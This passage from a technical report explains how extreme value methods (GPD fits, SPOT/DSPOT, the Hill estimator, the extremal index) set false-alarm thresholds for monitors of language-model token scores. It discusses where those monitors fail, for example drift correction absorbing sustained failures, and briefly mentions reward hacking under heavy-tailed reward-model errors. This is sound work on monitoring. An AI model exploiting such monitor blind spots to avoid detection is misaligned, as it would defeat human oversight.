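| 0.1 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 10.80 |

The three curves differ by only 0.2 nats at one in 2,000, where a modest sample has plenty of observations, but by 1.6 nats at one in 100,000 and by more than 5 at one in 10 million. The operator therefore can't use a good fit to the observed excesses to choose among the extrapolated levels. The largest extrapolated level is close to the 11.9-nat ceiling for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so a curve with no upper limit can't be right much beyond it.

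An operator who assumes ξ = 0 would set the alarm at 5.49 nats. If ξ is 0.1, sound tokens will exceed that level four times as often as intended. If ξ is −0.1, they will exceed it about 33 times less often, and the alarm will miss failures that a lower level would have caught.

Uncertainty about ξ also affects the length-adjusted peak. Suppose a 20,000-token answer peaks at 6 nats. If token scores are independent, the chance that a sound answer of this length peaks at least that high is 31% with ξ = 0.1, about 5% with ξ = 0, and about 0.01% with ξ = −0.1. Because ξ is hard to estimate to within 0.1, the same peak could be unremarkable or almost conclusive evidence of a failure.

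How far an operator has to extrapolate depends on the false-alarm rate they will accept. If exceedances are independent, a rate of one in 100,000 tokens flags about 2% of sound 2,000-token answers. A thousand such answers contain 2 million tokens, about 20 of which would exceed the alarm level, so the operator could estimate that level by counting. The GPD is more useful when the accepted rate or the sample is much smaller.

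Some uses of the GPD extrapolate far beyond the data. *Calibrating the Checksum* aims for fewer than one false alarm in a million multiplications, which requires a false-alarm rate of 2.4 in 10 billion per row, about 40 million times rarer than the exceedances used for the fit. By its own account, the paper uses the GPD because it is the standard model, not because it fits these data. The calculated level fell between the highest values in two sampling runs, so one run had a value above it. At the stated rate, that would be surprising unless the run covered billions of rows.

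### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives many exceedances, but some come from the body of the distribution, where the GPD approximation is poor. This biases the fit. A high threshold reduces the bias but leaves few exceedances, so the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

The normal distribution shows the bias clearly. Its tail index is zero in the limit, but the GPD that matches the mean and variance of its excesses has a negative tail index. The table leaves out sampling error, so the differences come from bias alone.

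| Threshold | Exceedances in 100,000 scores | Matching ξ | Estimated one-in-a-million level | Actual rate at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5,000 | −0.13 | 4.37 | 6.3 in a million |
| 99th percentile | 1,000 | −0.09 | 4.62 | 1.9 in a million |
| 99.9th percentile | 100 | −0.07 | 4.73 | 1.1 in a million |

The correct level is 4.75. The highest threshold nearly removes the bias, but with 100 exceedances the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. In the worked example, an error of that size moved the one-in-100,000 level by 0.6 to 1 nat.

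In theory, the best number of exceedances balances the two errors. Bücher and Zhou show that for some common types of tail, this number grows as the two-thirds power of the sample size, while the error in ξ shrinks as the cube root. With eight times as much data, the best number of exceedances would be four times as large and the error half as large. For the normal distribution, the bias shrinks more slowly than any power of the sample size. An operator can't use these results to set the threshold for a particular dataset, because the type of tail is unknown.

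Two plots can help. The mean-excess plot shows the average excess over each candidate threshold v. If the GPD holds above u, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, it also holds above any higher v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). For ξ below 1, the average excess is then

[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in v. In the worked example, the average excess stays at 0.40 nats if ξ = 0. Between thresholds of 3 and 4 nats, it rises from 0.44 to 0.56 if ξ = 0.1, and falls from 0.36 to 0.27 if ξ = −0.1. The operator looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the plot is roughly straight. The right-hand end is usually erratic because it averages only a few scores.

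The parameter-stability plot shows the fitted ξ at each threshold v, with a confidence interval. Above a suitable threshold, ξ should be roughly constant, as should σ − ξv, where σ is the scale fitted at v. Operators often choose a threshold from the first stable range, although Bücher and Zhou warn that estimates are often sensitive to this choice.

A tail index estimated at a single threshold can be misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of 30,000 completions from each of four language models and compared the tail indices. At the 97th percentile, two of the models differed by 0.139, with acceptable fits and confidence intervals that didn't overlap. But one model's estimate shifted by more than 0.05 at nearby thresholds, so Zhou rejected the result. Across thresholds from the 70th to the 98.5th percentile, each model's estimates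 had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19.

Reading plots by eye is also impractical if the threshold has to change often. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) raises this problem for training, where each update changes the distribution of losses. An operator who recalibrates an alarm for every new model and prompt type would face a similar problem.

### SPOT and DSPOT

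Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, automated the method for data that arrive one value at a time. Their algorithm, SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), has two thresholds: a lower one, t, for collecting excesses, and an alarm level, z, for flagging anomalies. It works as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 initial values and set t at their 98th percentile.
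2. Fit a GPD to the excesses over t and calculate z for the target rate q.
3. If a new value is above z, flag it and leave it out of the model.
4. If it is between t and z, add its excess to the collection, refit the GPD and recalculate z.
5. If it is at or below t, just add one to the count of values seen.

The algorithm stores only the excesses, and a Python version processed more than 1,000 values a second on a laptop. That is probably fast enough to follow a single answer as a model writes it.

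Fixing the threshold at the 98th percentile removes the need to choose it by reading a plot. Siffer and colleagues considered the mean-excess plot but found it less stable and likely to give absurd values. However, only 20 of 1,000 initial values exceed the 98th percentile, so the first alarm level is very uncertain. Leaving flagged values out of the fit stops anomalies from raising the alarm level, but it also removes values that are extreme only by chance, which makes the fitted tail slightly too light.

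In a test on independent normal values with q set at one in 1,000, the average error in the alarm level z was small and shrank as more data arrived, whatever the size of the initial batch. Each run had 15,000 values, of which about 15 should exceed the correct level, so the test didn't require much extrapolation. A small error in the level can also cause a larger error in the false-alarm rate. A level 5% too low would raise that rate from 1 to about 1.7 in 1,000.

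They also used SPOT to detect network attacks from the share of connection requests in successive 50-millisecond windows. With q set to one in 10,000, it caught 86% of the malicious traffic flows, with a false-positive rate just under 4%. That false-positive rate isn't directly comparable to q, because it counts flows while q applies to windows, and flagging a window flags every flow in it, including harmless ones. The same problem would arise with text if q applied to tokens while the operator counted false alarms per answer.

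SPOT assumes that the distribution stays the same over time. DSPOT, the version for drifting data, subtracts a moving average before applying the same steps:

1. Average the last d values that SPOT didn't flag.
2. Subtract this average from the new value.
3. Run SPOT on the difference.
4. Update the average, unless the new value was flagged.

Suppose an alarm goes off when a token's entropy is 2.5 nats above the moving average. The alarm level is then 2.8 nats when recent tokens average 0.3, and 3.7 when they average 1.2. Mu and colleagues' rule for flagging tokens similarly compares each token with the previous 25, but it measures the difference in standard deviations instead of fitting a tail.

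The drift correction could hide the kind of failure that seems common in long reasoning, where uncertainty stays high for hundreds of tokens. If entropy rises from 0.3 to 1.5 nats and stays there, the rise is too small to trigger this alarm, and the moving average absorbs it after d tokens. If there is a lasting rise of 3 nats, DSPOT flags every token and never updates the average, so the alarm continues even if the text has only moved on to a harder but legitimate topic.

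DSPOT also adapts only to changes in the average. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes that DSPOT doesn't model complex dependence over time or let the shape of the tail vary with circumstances. If an answer switches from code to prose and the scores become more spread out, subtracting the average won't correct for the wider spread. In Siffer and colleagues' test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the upper alarm level stayed too high after the pattern of peaks changed, because DSPOT kept all the earlier peaks. They suggest keeping only the most recent ones.

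### Use on language-model scores

Nobody appears to have published a test of SPOT, DSPOT or any other GPD-based alarm threshold on token scores. The closest studies score whole completions or prompts, or apply these methods to other kinds of data.

Zhou also fitted GPDs to the mean negative log-likelihood of each completion under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models that wrote the completions. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit in all five conditions at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles, so the GPD shouldn't be assumed to fit language-model scores at ordinary thresholds. Each score was an average over a completion, so the result isn't direct evidence about peaks. With about 1,450 exceedances per condition at the 95th percentile, the test could also detect a mismatch too small to matter for an alarm.

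For toxicity, Zhou got acceptable fits at the 99th percentile after converting the classifier's probabilities to logits, which removes the pile-up of scores just below 1. The same conversion would make sense for a trained probe whose output lies between 0 and 1.

Jones and colleagues' straight-line forecasts for prompts are closely related to a GPD with ξ fixed at zero, since both assume an exponential tail. Fixing ξ removes the largest source of sampling error but introduces bias if the tail isn't exponential.

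SPOT is still common in time-series anomaly detection. *THEMIS* (2025) applies it to scores computed from the internal representations of a pretrained time-series model, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to a probe on a language model. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies the SPOT threshold by an adjustable factor to make the detector more or less sensitive. After that adjustment, q no longer gives the false-alarm rate, and setting that rate is the main reason to fit a tail.

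*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses the GPD as intended but does not test its main advantage. The paper notes that a GPD can in principle provide thresholds for events so rare that fewer than one would be expected in the data, but it tests only more common events, at rates of one in 100 and one in 1,000.

### Comparison with block maxima

Block maxima can be more efficient than peaks over threshold, even though it uses fewer of the high scores. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2013) compared the two methods on independent data, using estimators based on weighted averages of the ordered observations. For the same number of selected observations, block maxima had lower variance but usually larger bias. With the best number for each method, block maxima had lower total error over much of the range studied, including negative and small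 positive values of ξ. Peaks over threshold could do better when ξ was above about 0.2.

The result depends on how the curve is fitted. Bücher and Zhou report that with maximum likelihood, peaks over threshold has the smaller total error, and that this combination is the best of the four when both approximations improve at the same rate. If the rates differ, either method can be better, depending on the distribution.

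Peaks over threshold generally needs more exceedances than there are blocks to outperform block maxima. Ferreira and de Haan cite a 1973 study by Cunnane, which found that for ξ = 0, peaks over threshold estimated high levels better only with more than 1.65 exceedances per block. Token data can easily meet that condition. If each answer is a block and 0.5% of tokens are above the threshold, a 2,000-token answer has ten exceedances on average.

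Even when tokens are dependent, the maxima of long blocks are nearly independent, so the usual standard errors are reasonable. Neighbouring exceedances, however, often belong to the same cluster, so they provide less information than the same number of independent exceedances. In an extreme example, *DANTE* (2026), which looks for anomalies in gravitational-wave detector data, fitted a GPD to 36,941 exceedances of a score that compares pairs of data segments. Each segment appeared in many pairs, so the effective sample size was only about 608. Ignoring this dependence gives a standard error of 0.0044 for ξ, whereas 608 independent exceedances would give about 0.034.

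Peaks over threshold estimates the level that a single token exceeds at a given rate, while block maxima estimates the level for the peak of a whole block. An operator who limits false alarms per answer needs the block level. Converting between the two requires the extremal index θ, a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when extremes cluster more. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the level, the false-alarm rate for a 2,000-token answer is about 2% when θ = 1, but only about 0.5% when θ = 0.25.

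Both methods need tuning, one through its threshold and the other through its block size. Statisticians have developed formal rules and bias corrections for choosing the threshold, but Bücher and Zhou found no comparable work on block size. Data often come in natural blocks, such as years or answers, which avoids the choice but makes the block size hard to change if the GEV fits poorly. Using overlapping blocks can reduce the variance somewhat without increasing the bias. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) combines the two methods, replacing the choice of block size with a choice of how many high values to use, but only for heavy tails.

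Block maxima work better than a threshold when there are many short answers of similar length. Each answer provides one peak, peaks from different prompts are close to independent, and the fitted level corresponds directly to a false-alarm rate per answer. If the answers have only 10 or 20 tokens, the GEV may not fit, and it may be better to pool their tokens and use a threshold.

For a single long answer, peaks over threshold is more suitable than block maxima. A 20,000-token answer has only one overall maximum, and cutting it into 500-token windows gives 40 maxima, while a threshold passed by 0.5% of tokens gives about 100 exceedances. Those exceedances describe the tail for one prompt and topic, and they are useful for calibration only if the part of the answer they come from is sound. If the model goes wrong early, as Zhu and colleagues found it often does, SPOT would include the failure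 in its calibration data and set the alarm level too high for the rest of the answer.

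## The tail index and how reliably it can be estimated

The tail index ξ describes how quickly scores become rarer as they become more extreme. An operator can estimate it fairly well by pooling high scores from hundreds of sound answers, but a single answer has too few high scores for a useful estimate. Scores with an upper limit, such as probabilities, can give estimates that seem precise but are badly wrong.

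### What the tail index adds

Two sets of scores can have the same mean, the same share above a threshold and the same average excess over it, yet differ greatly in their rarest values. Under the GPD, the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), so a change in the scale σ can offset a change in ξ. In every row below, 0.5% of scores exceed a threshold of 3, and the average excess is 0.4.

| ξ | σ | Level exceeded once in 100,000 scores | Once in 10 million |
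|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.48 | 4.71 | 5.12 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 5.49 | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 6.95 | 15.33 |

The worst 0.5% of scores average 3.4 in all three rows, so expected shortfall at that level doesn't reveal the difference either.

However, ξ doesn't depend on how large or how common the exceedances are. If every excess doubles, σ doubles but ξ stays the same. If exceedances become twice as common but keep the same distribution, ξ also stays the same. A model could therefore become much more uncertain or toxic without any change in ξ.

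Tail shape can still matter. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Zhou cites a 2024 proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, training can produce arbitrarily high rewards while the language model's behaviour hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, partly with the Hill estimator, and concluded the tails were light in practice.

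### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator compares the k highest scores with the next one down. With X₍₁₎ as the highest score, X₍₂₎ as the second highest and so on, Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, define it as

H = (1/k) Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i from 1 to k

Suppose the six highest scores in a sample are 20, 12, 9, 7, 6 and 5. With k = 5, dividing the first five by the sixth gives 4, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.39, 0.88, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.18, and their average, 0.67, is the estimate of ξ.

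This works because in a power-law tail, where P(score > x) is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), the logarithm of the score has an exponential tail with scale ξ. The average excess of an exponential tail equals its scale.

If k is small enough for bias to be negligible, the standard error is about ξ/√k, which follows from the limiting variance in Tang, Wang and Li (2025), *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index*. In the example, the standard error is 0.30, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.26.

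The Hill estimator is valid only if ξ is above zero. Unless there are ties, every ratio in the formula is above 1, so the estimate is positive whatever the data. For the 1,000 highest of 100,000 exponential scores, the estimate is about 0.18, although the true ξ is 0. The standard error formula gives 0.006, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

The estimate also depends on where the score scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all six scores in the example lowers the estimate from 0.67 to 0.30, although the gaps between the scores haven't changed. Aban and Meerschaert developed a version of the estimator that also estimates the shift. Fitting a GPD avoids the problem because it uses only the excesses over the threshold.

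Choosing k has the same trade-off as choosing a threshold. Analysts often draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for each k, and look for a range of k where the estimate is stable. Drees and colleagues found that this works well mainly for distributions close to an exact power law. They recommend also drawing the plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the small values of k.

In one of their simulations, the scores came from a Student's t-distribution with a ξ of 0.1. With samples of 1,000, an automated version of the plot had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.13. Even the best fixed k, which an analyst could find only by knowing the true distribution, had an error of nearly 0.1, almost as large as ξ.

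Confidence intervals can also be too narrow. For simulated heavy-tailed samples of 500, Tang and colleagues found that 95% intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true ξ less than 95% of the time. Coverage was close to 95% with their method, which adds noise to the exceedances to simulate the estimator's error.

### Maximum likelihood and its standard error

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a GPD, doesn't require a heavy tail. Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out its properties for all three types of tail. For k independent exceedances, the standard error of ξ is approximately

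(1 + ξ)/√k

With 100 exceedances, the standard error of the estimated ξ is 0.10 if ξ is 0 and 0.12 if ξ is 0.2. The Hill estimator would have a standard error of only 0.02 in the second case, because it assumes a power law and so has less to estimate.

The formula is a large-sample approximation. *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Giles, Feng and Godwin, 2011) tests the method on small samples, using 50,000 simulated samples for each setting. The table converts the percentage errors it reports for 100 exceedances into units of ξ.

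| True ξ | Standard error from the formula | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The estimates are slightly too low on average, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. Giles and colleagues derived a correction that removed most of this bias for positive ξ. But at ξ = 0.1 it reduced the typical error only from 0.12 to 0.11, because most of the error is sampling noise.

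Maximum likelihood is also sensitive to contamination. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) shows that a single bad observation can in principle move the estimate without limit, although its influence grows only with the logarithm of its size. An undetected failure among the calibration answers could therefore distort the estimate of ξ.

The standard error formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate requires ξ above −0.5. When ξ is below −1, no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted upper limit approaches the highest observation.

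The moment estimator works for any ξ. It uses M₁, the Hill estimate, and M₂, the average of the squared logarithms:

ξ ≈ M₁ + 1 − 1/[2(1 − M₁²/M₂)]

For the six scores in the earlier example, M₁ is 0.674 and M₂ is 0.636, so the estimate is −0.07. This implies a tail with an upper limit, while the other method implies a heavy tail from the same data, so five exceedances are too few to estimate ξ reliably.

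| Estimator | Valid for | Standard error with 100 independent exceedances and ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | ξ above 0 | 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood | ξ above −0.5 | 0.12 |
| Moment | any ξ | 0.10 |

The last standard error comes from a variance of 1 + ξ² for non-negative ξ. *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the parameters of Generalized Extreme Value distribution* (2024) gives this formula and a longer one for negative ξ.

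### Scores with an upper limit

Token entropy has a maximum, so its tail can't be heavy in the strict sense, which requires a positive ξ. Researchers often use "heavy-tailed" more loosely. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) applies the term to the entropy of tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning, and *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* describes a "striking long tail" in how much each token contributes to total entropy. Both descriptions mean that a minority of tokens have much higher entropy than the rest, which is possible with any ξ. For example, if 80% of tokens had zero entropy and the rest had entropies distributed uniformly between 0 and 4, ξ would be −1.

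An upper limit doesn't guarantee a negative ξ either, because ξ is zero if scores become rare fast enough near the limit. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which selects documents for a language model to consult, explicitly assumes a negative ξ for its bounded similarity scores.

The highest entropies in an answer are usually far below the ceiling, so a GPD fitted to them could still have a positive ξ and describe the observed range well.

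Probabilities cause more trouble because many of them do come close to their limit. Classifiers and trained probes usually compute a logit, which has no limit, and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. Logits of −5, −3 and −1 become probabilities of 0.007, 0.047 and 0.27, and logits of 3 and 5 become 0.953 and 0.993. Adding 2 to the logit therefore multiplies a low probability by about six or seven but only slightly raises a probability near 1.

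Converting logits to probabilities can distort ξ in either direction. Among low probabilities, the conversion turns an exponential tail into a power law. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale 1, the probabilities have an apparent ξ of about 1 until they approach their upper limit. Near that limit, very different texts get almost the same score. Zhou shows that if enough scores pile up there, the estimate tends towards −1 as the threshold approaches the limit. The tail index therefore depends partly on the scale researchers choose for the scores.

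### Zhou's test of four language models

Zhou designed the toxicity comparison to test whether ξ distinguishes language models that have the same average toxicity, both overall and over their worst tenth of completions. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). Each model wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier scored the completions.

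Before these runs, Zhou set five conditions, or gates, for comparing two models:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean toxicity lies within ±0.10 on the logit scale.
2. The interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson–Darling test doesn't reject the GPD for either model.
5. Neither estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

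If a pair passes all five gates, Zhou counts a difference in ξ as real when it is above 0.10 and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. No pair met this standard, but three results would have looked convincing without the gates.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had random noise added to its inputs. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the GPD passed the goodness-of-fit test in both conditions. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, and sampling error alone could easily produce the pilot's difference of 0.28.

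Another came from fitting probabilities instead of logits.

| Model | ξ from probabilities, 95th percentile | ξ from logits, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

The values in the middle column suggest extremely heavy tails. Mistral-Nemo's value can't describe the whole tail, because a GPD with ξ of 1 or more has an infinite mean and a probability can't exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four probability fits but none of the logit fits.

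The two columns differ in threshold as well as scale, so the conversion to logits may not explain the whole change. For Mistral-Nemo, Zhou also reports a fit to probabilities at the 99th percentile, where ξ was −1.01 and 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9. A violent line of fiction, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument scored within 0.003 of each other.

Zhou attributes the high values of ξ at the 95th percentile to the upper limit too, but a pile-up at that limit should push ξ towards −1. The more likely cause is that the conversion stretches low probabilities, since the average toxicity for Qwen2.5-3B was only about 0.003.

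The remaining false positive was the difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, which Zhou rejected as unstable. Of 30 comparisons (six pairs of models at five thresholds), it was the only one that passed every check except the stability gate.

The GPD also failed to fit Zhou's mean negative log-likelihood scores, which have no upper limit, so a limit can't explain that failure. Many of the highest scores came from code, boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers, so the tail probably contained several kinds of text. Token scores could have the same problem in answers that combine prose, code and formulas.

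### How many exceedances a comparison needs

Zhou derives a minimum sample size from the standard error of ξ. To detect a difference Δ between two independent sets of scores, each set needs at least

k = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances. For a 5% false-positive rate, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. If ξ is near 0 and Δ is 0.10, k is 2 × 2.8²/0.01, or about 1,570. The last column converts this into tokens for a threshold that 0.5% of them exceed, assuming they are independent.

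| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per set | Completions, if 5% exceed the threshold | Tokens, if 0.5% exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 1.26 million |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 314,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 78,600 |

Zhou's rule for accepting a difference is stricter than the test behind this formula. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per set, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The true difference had to be about 0.15 for the rule to detect it 80% of the time.

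This makes the negative result for the four models fairly weak. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in mean toxicity and in their worst tenth to compare. At the 99th percentile, their tail indices differed by 0.095, with overlapping confidence intervals. Zhou concludes only that the study didn't detect a difference above 0.10, and acknowledges choosing the 0.10 cutoff after seeing the data.

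The comparison also doesn't meet Zhou's own requirements. The top 1% of 30,000 completions gives only 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the required 500. The stability check can't be completed because it needs a threshold two percentile points above the 99th, which doesn't exist.

The study covers one set of prompts, and no genuine difference in real data has yet passed its gates. It scores whole completions, so it doesn't measure the tail of token scores within an answer. Its warnings about small samples, bounded scores and threshold choice should still apply to token scores, because they concern the estimation method.

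### Why one answer isn't enough

Suppose an operator fits a GPD to each 2,000-token answer and flags answers with a high ξ. If the threshold is the answer's 95th percentile, there are 100 exceedances. If they are independent and ξ is near 0, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.3.

The table shows how such an alarm would perform if ξ were 0 in every sound answer and higher by a fixed amount in every failed one, and if the estimates were unbiased and normally distributed with the standard error from the formula.

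| Increase in ξ in failed answers | AUROC | Failures caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 39% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.75, the alarm would miss 89% of failures. The real figures would probably be worse, because sound answers don't all have the same ξ. If the true values varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 among both sound and failed answers, the AUROC in the middle row would drop to 0.69 and the detection rate to 6%. Dependence between neighbouring tokens would increase the error further.

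A higher threshold would leave even less data. At the 99.5th percentile, a 2,000-token answer has ten exceedances, and the standard error is about 0.32. The standard error falls only slowly as answers get longer. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two answers' tail indices at the 95th percentile would take 31,400 independent tokens from each, which is more than the average competition solution contains in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

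There is also no clear reason to expect a higher ξ in failed answers. If a failure doubled every excess, ξ would stay the same, but the average excess would double. With an exponential tail and 100 independent exceedances, the standard error of the average excess is 10% of its value, so a doubling would be easy to detect.

An operator can instead estimate ξ once from many sound answers and use it to set the alarm level. A thousand answers with ten exceedances each give 10,000 in total, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.01 if the exceedances were independent. With a sample that large, the choice of threshold and the mix of texts are likely to cause more error than sampling noise does.

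## Dependence between neighbouring tokens

When high token scores cluster, a long answer has fewer separate chances of a false alarm than it has tokens. The highest score can still follow a GEV distribution, and a single number, the extremal index θ, corrects the false-alarm rate for the clustering. There seems to be no published estimate of θ for token scores, and the correlations researchers have measured can't replace it.

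### Why neighbouring scores are related

Because a model builds on its own text, each token can change the scores of the tokens after it. This sometimes keeps high scores apart. Wang and colleagues found that tokens that finish a word or an expression usually have low entropy. A high score at the start of a word or expression is therefore often followed by several low ones.

In other places, high scores cluster because the model is unsure how to continue for a whole passage. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* looks for such passages by keeping only five-token windows in which most tokens are in the answer's top 5% by entropy. If high-entropy tokens fell at random, about one window in 860 would qualify. Counting the windows that qualify in sound answers would be a simple test for clustering.

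### The peak of a dependent series

Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, proved that the main result of extreme value theory holds even when neighbouring values are strongly dependent, provided that two conditions are met. First, the series must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change from beginning to end. Second, distant stretches must be nearly independent at high levels. Knowing that all the scores in one stretch stay below a high level should barely change the probability that the scores in a distant stretch do too.

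If independent scores with the same distribution F would have a GEV limit G, the peak of the dependent series then has the limit G^θ, provided that θ exists and is above zero. For a long answer,

P(peak ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

The exponent is nθ because exceedances of a high level arrive in clusters with a mean size of 1/θ. If a token exceeds the level with probability p, an answer has np exceedances on average but only npθ clusters. Leadbetter showed that the clusters occur as a Poisson process, so the chance that an answer has none is about exp(−npθ).

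For example, if a sound token exceeds the alarm level with probability 0.0001, an answer of 2,000 sound tokens has 0.2 exceedances on average, whatever the value of θ.

| θ | Mean cluster size | False-alarm rate, 2,000 tokens | False-alarm rate, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5% | 39% |

With θ = 0.25, fewer sound answers set off the alarm, but those that do contain about four exceedances each.

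Clustering therefore lowers the peak just as shortening the answer would, and it leaves the tail index unchanged. With ξ = 0, σ = 0.3 nats and θ = 0.25, peaks are 0.42 nats lower than they would be if tokens were independent.

An operator who fits a GEV directly to the peaks of sound answers doesn't need θ, because those peaks already reflect the clustering. Operators do need θ to convert a GPD's rate per token into a rate per answer, or to adjust a peak for length. The length-adjusted peak becomes F₀(peak)^(nθ). For the earlier 20,000-token answer with a peak of 10, a θ of 0.25 raises the adjusted value from 0.40 to 0.80, so the same peak looks more unusual.

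The requirement that distant parts be nearly independent may fail when an operator pools answers to many prompts. A hard prompt can raise the scores of every token in its answer, so two tokens from the same answer remain related however far apart they are. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a similar problem in general terms, in which a slowly mixing chain stays close to its initial state for many steps. Even if the start of an answer would eventually stop affecting later tokens, the answer may end long before then.

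### Correlation is not clustering

Ordinary correlation measures how scores move together over their whole range, while θ depends only on the highest scores. Two constructed series show how much these measures can differ.

In the first, each score is the larger of two neighbouring independent draws, so the highest draw appears in two consecutive scores. The peak of n scores is the peak of n + 1 draws. If a draw has distribution H, a score has distribution F = H², and

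P(peak ≤ x) = H(x)^(n+1) = F(x)^((n+1)/2)

so θ is 1/2.

The second is a Gaussian autoregressive series, in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent normal noise. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, yet θ is 1. According to Leadbetter, θ is 1 for any stationary Gaussian series whose correlation at distance h shrinks faster than 1/log h, which is a very weak condition.

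In a third example, Davis, Mikosch and Zhao (*Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation*, 2013) replace the normal noise with heavy-tailed noise from a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom.

| Series | Correlation between neighbours | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | 1 |
| Autoregressive, normal noise | 0.8 | 1 |
| Larger of two neighbouring uniform draws | 0.4 | 0.5 |
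| Autoregressive, heavy-tailed noise | undefined (infinite variance) | about 0.37 |

With heavy-tailed noise, one very large shock produces the extreme value, and the series then falls by only about a fifth at each step, so the next several values stay high. With normal noise, an extreme value usually builds up from several moderate shocks, and the series stays at that level only if another upward shock follows.

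But θ describes the limit as the level rises, and the Gaussian series approaches that limit slowly. After a value above the 99th percentile, the next value is also above it 38% of the time. At the 99.99th percentile, this falls to 19%, still far more than the 0.01% expected under independence. A series with θ = 1 can therefore produce groups of exceedances at the levels an operator would use.

Davis and colleagues recommend the extremogram, which in its simplest form is the chance that a score is extreme given that the score h positions earlier was extreme. An operator could plot it for token scores at several thresholds to see whether extreme scores cluster less as the threshold rises.

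### Estimating θ from a short sequence

Suppose a 70-token answer has seven scores above a threshold of 2 nats.

| Position | 5 | 6 | 8 | 48 | 49 | 58 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Declustering means grouping exceedances into clusters. The runs method, which *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* sets out, starts a new cluster after at least m consecutive scores that don't exceed the threshold. With m = 5, the single low score at position 7 doesn't break a cluster, but the eight low scores between positions 49 and 58 do. This gives three clusters: positions 5 to 8, 48 to 49, and 58 to 59. The estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, which is 3/7, or about 0.43.

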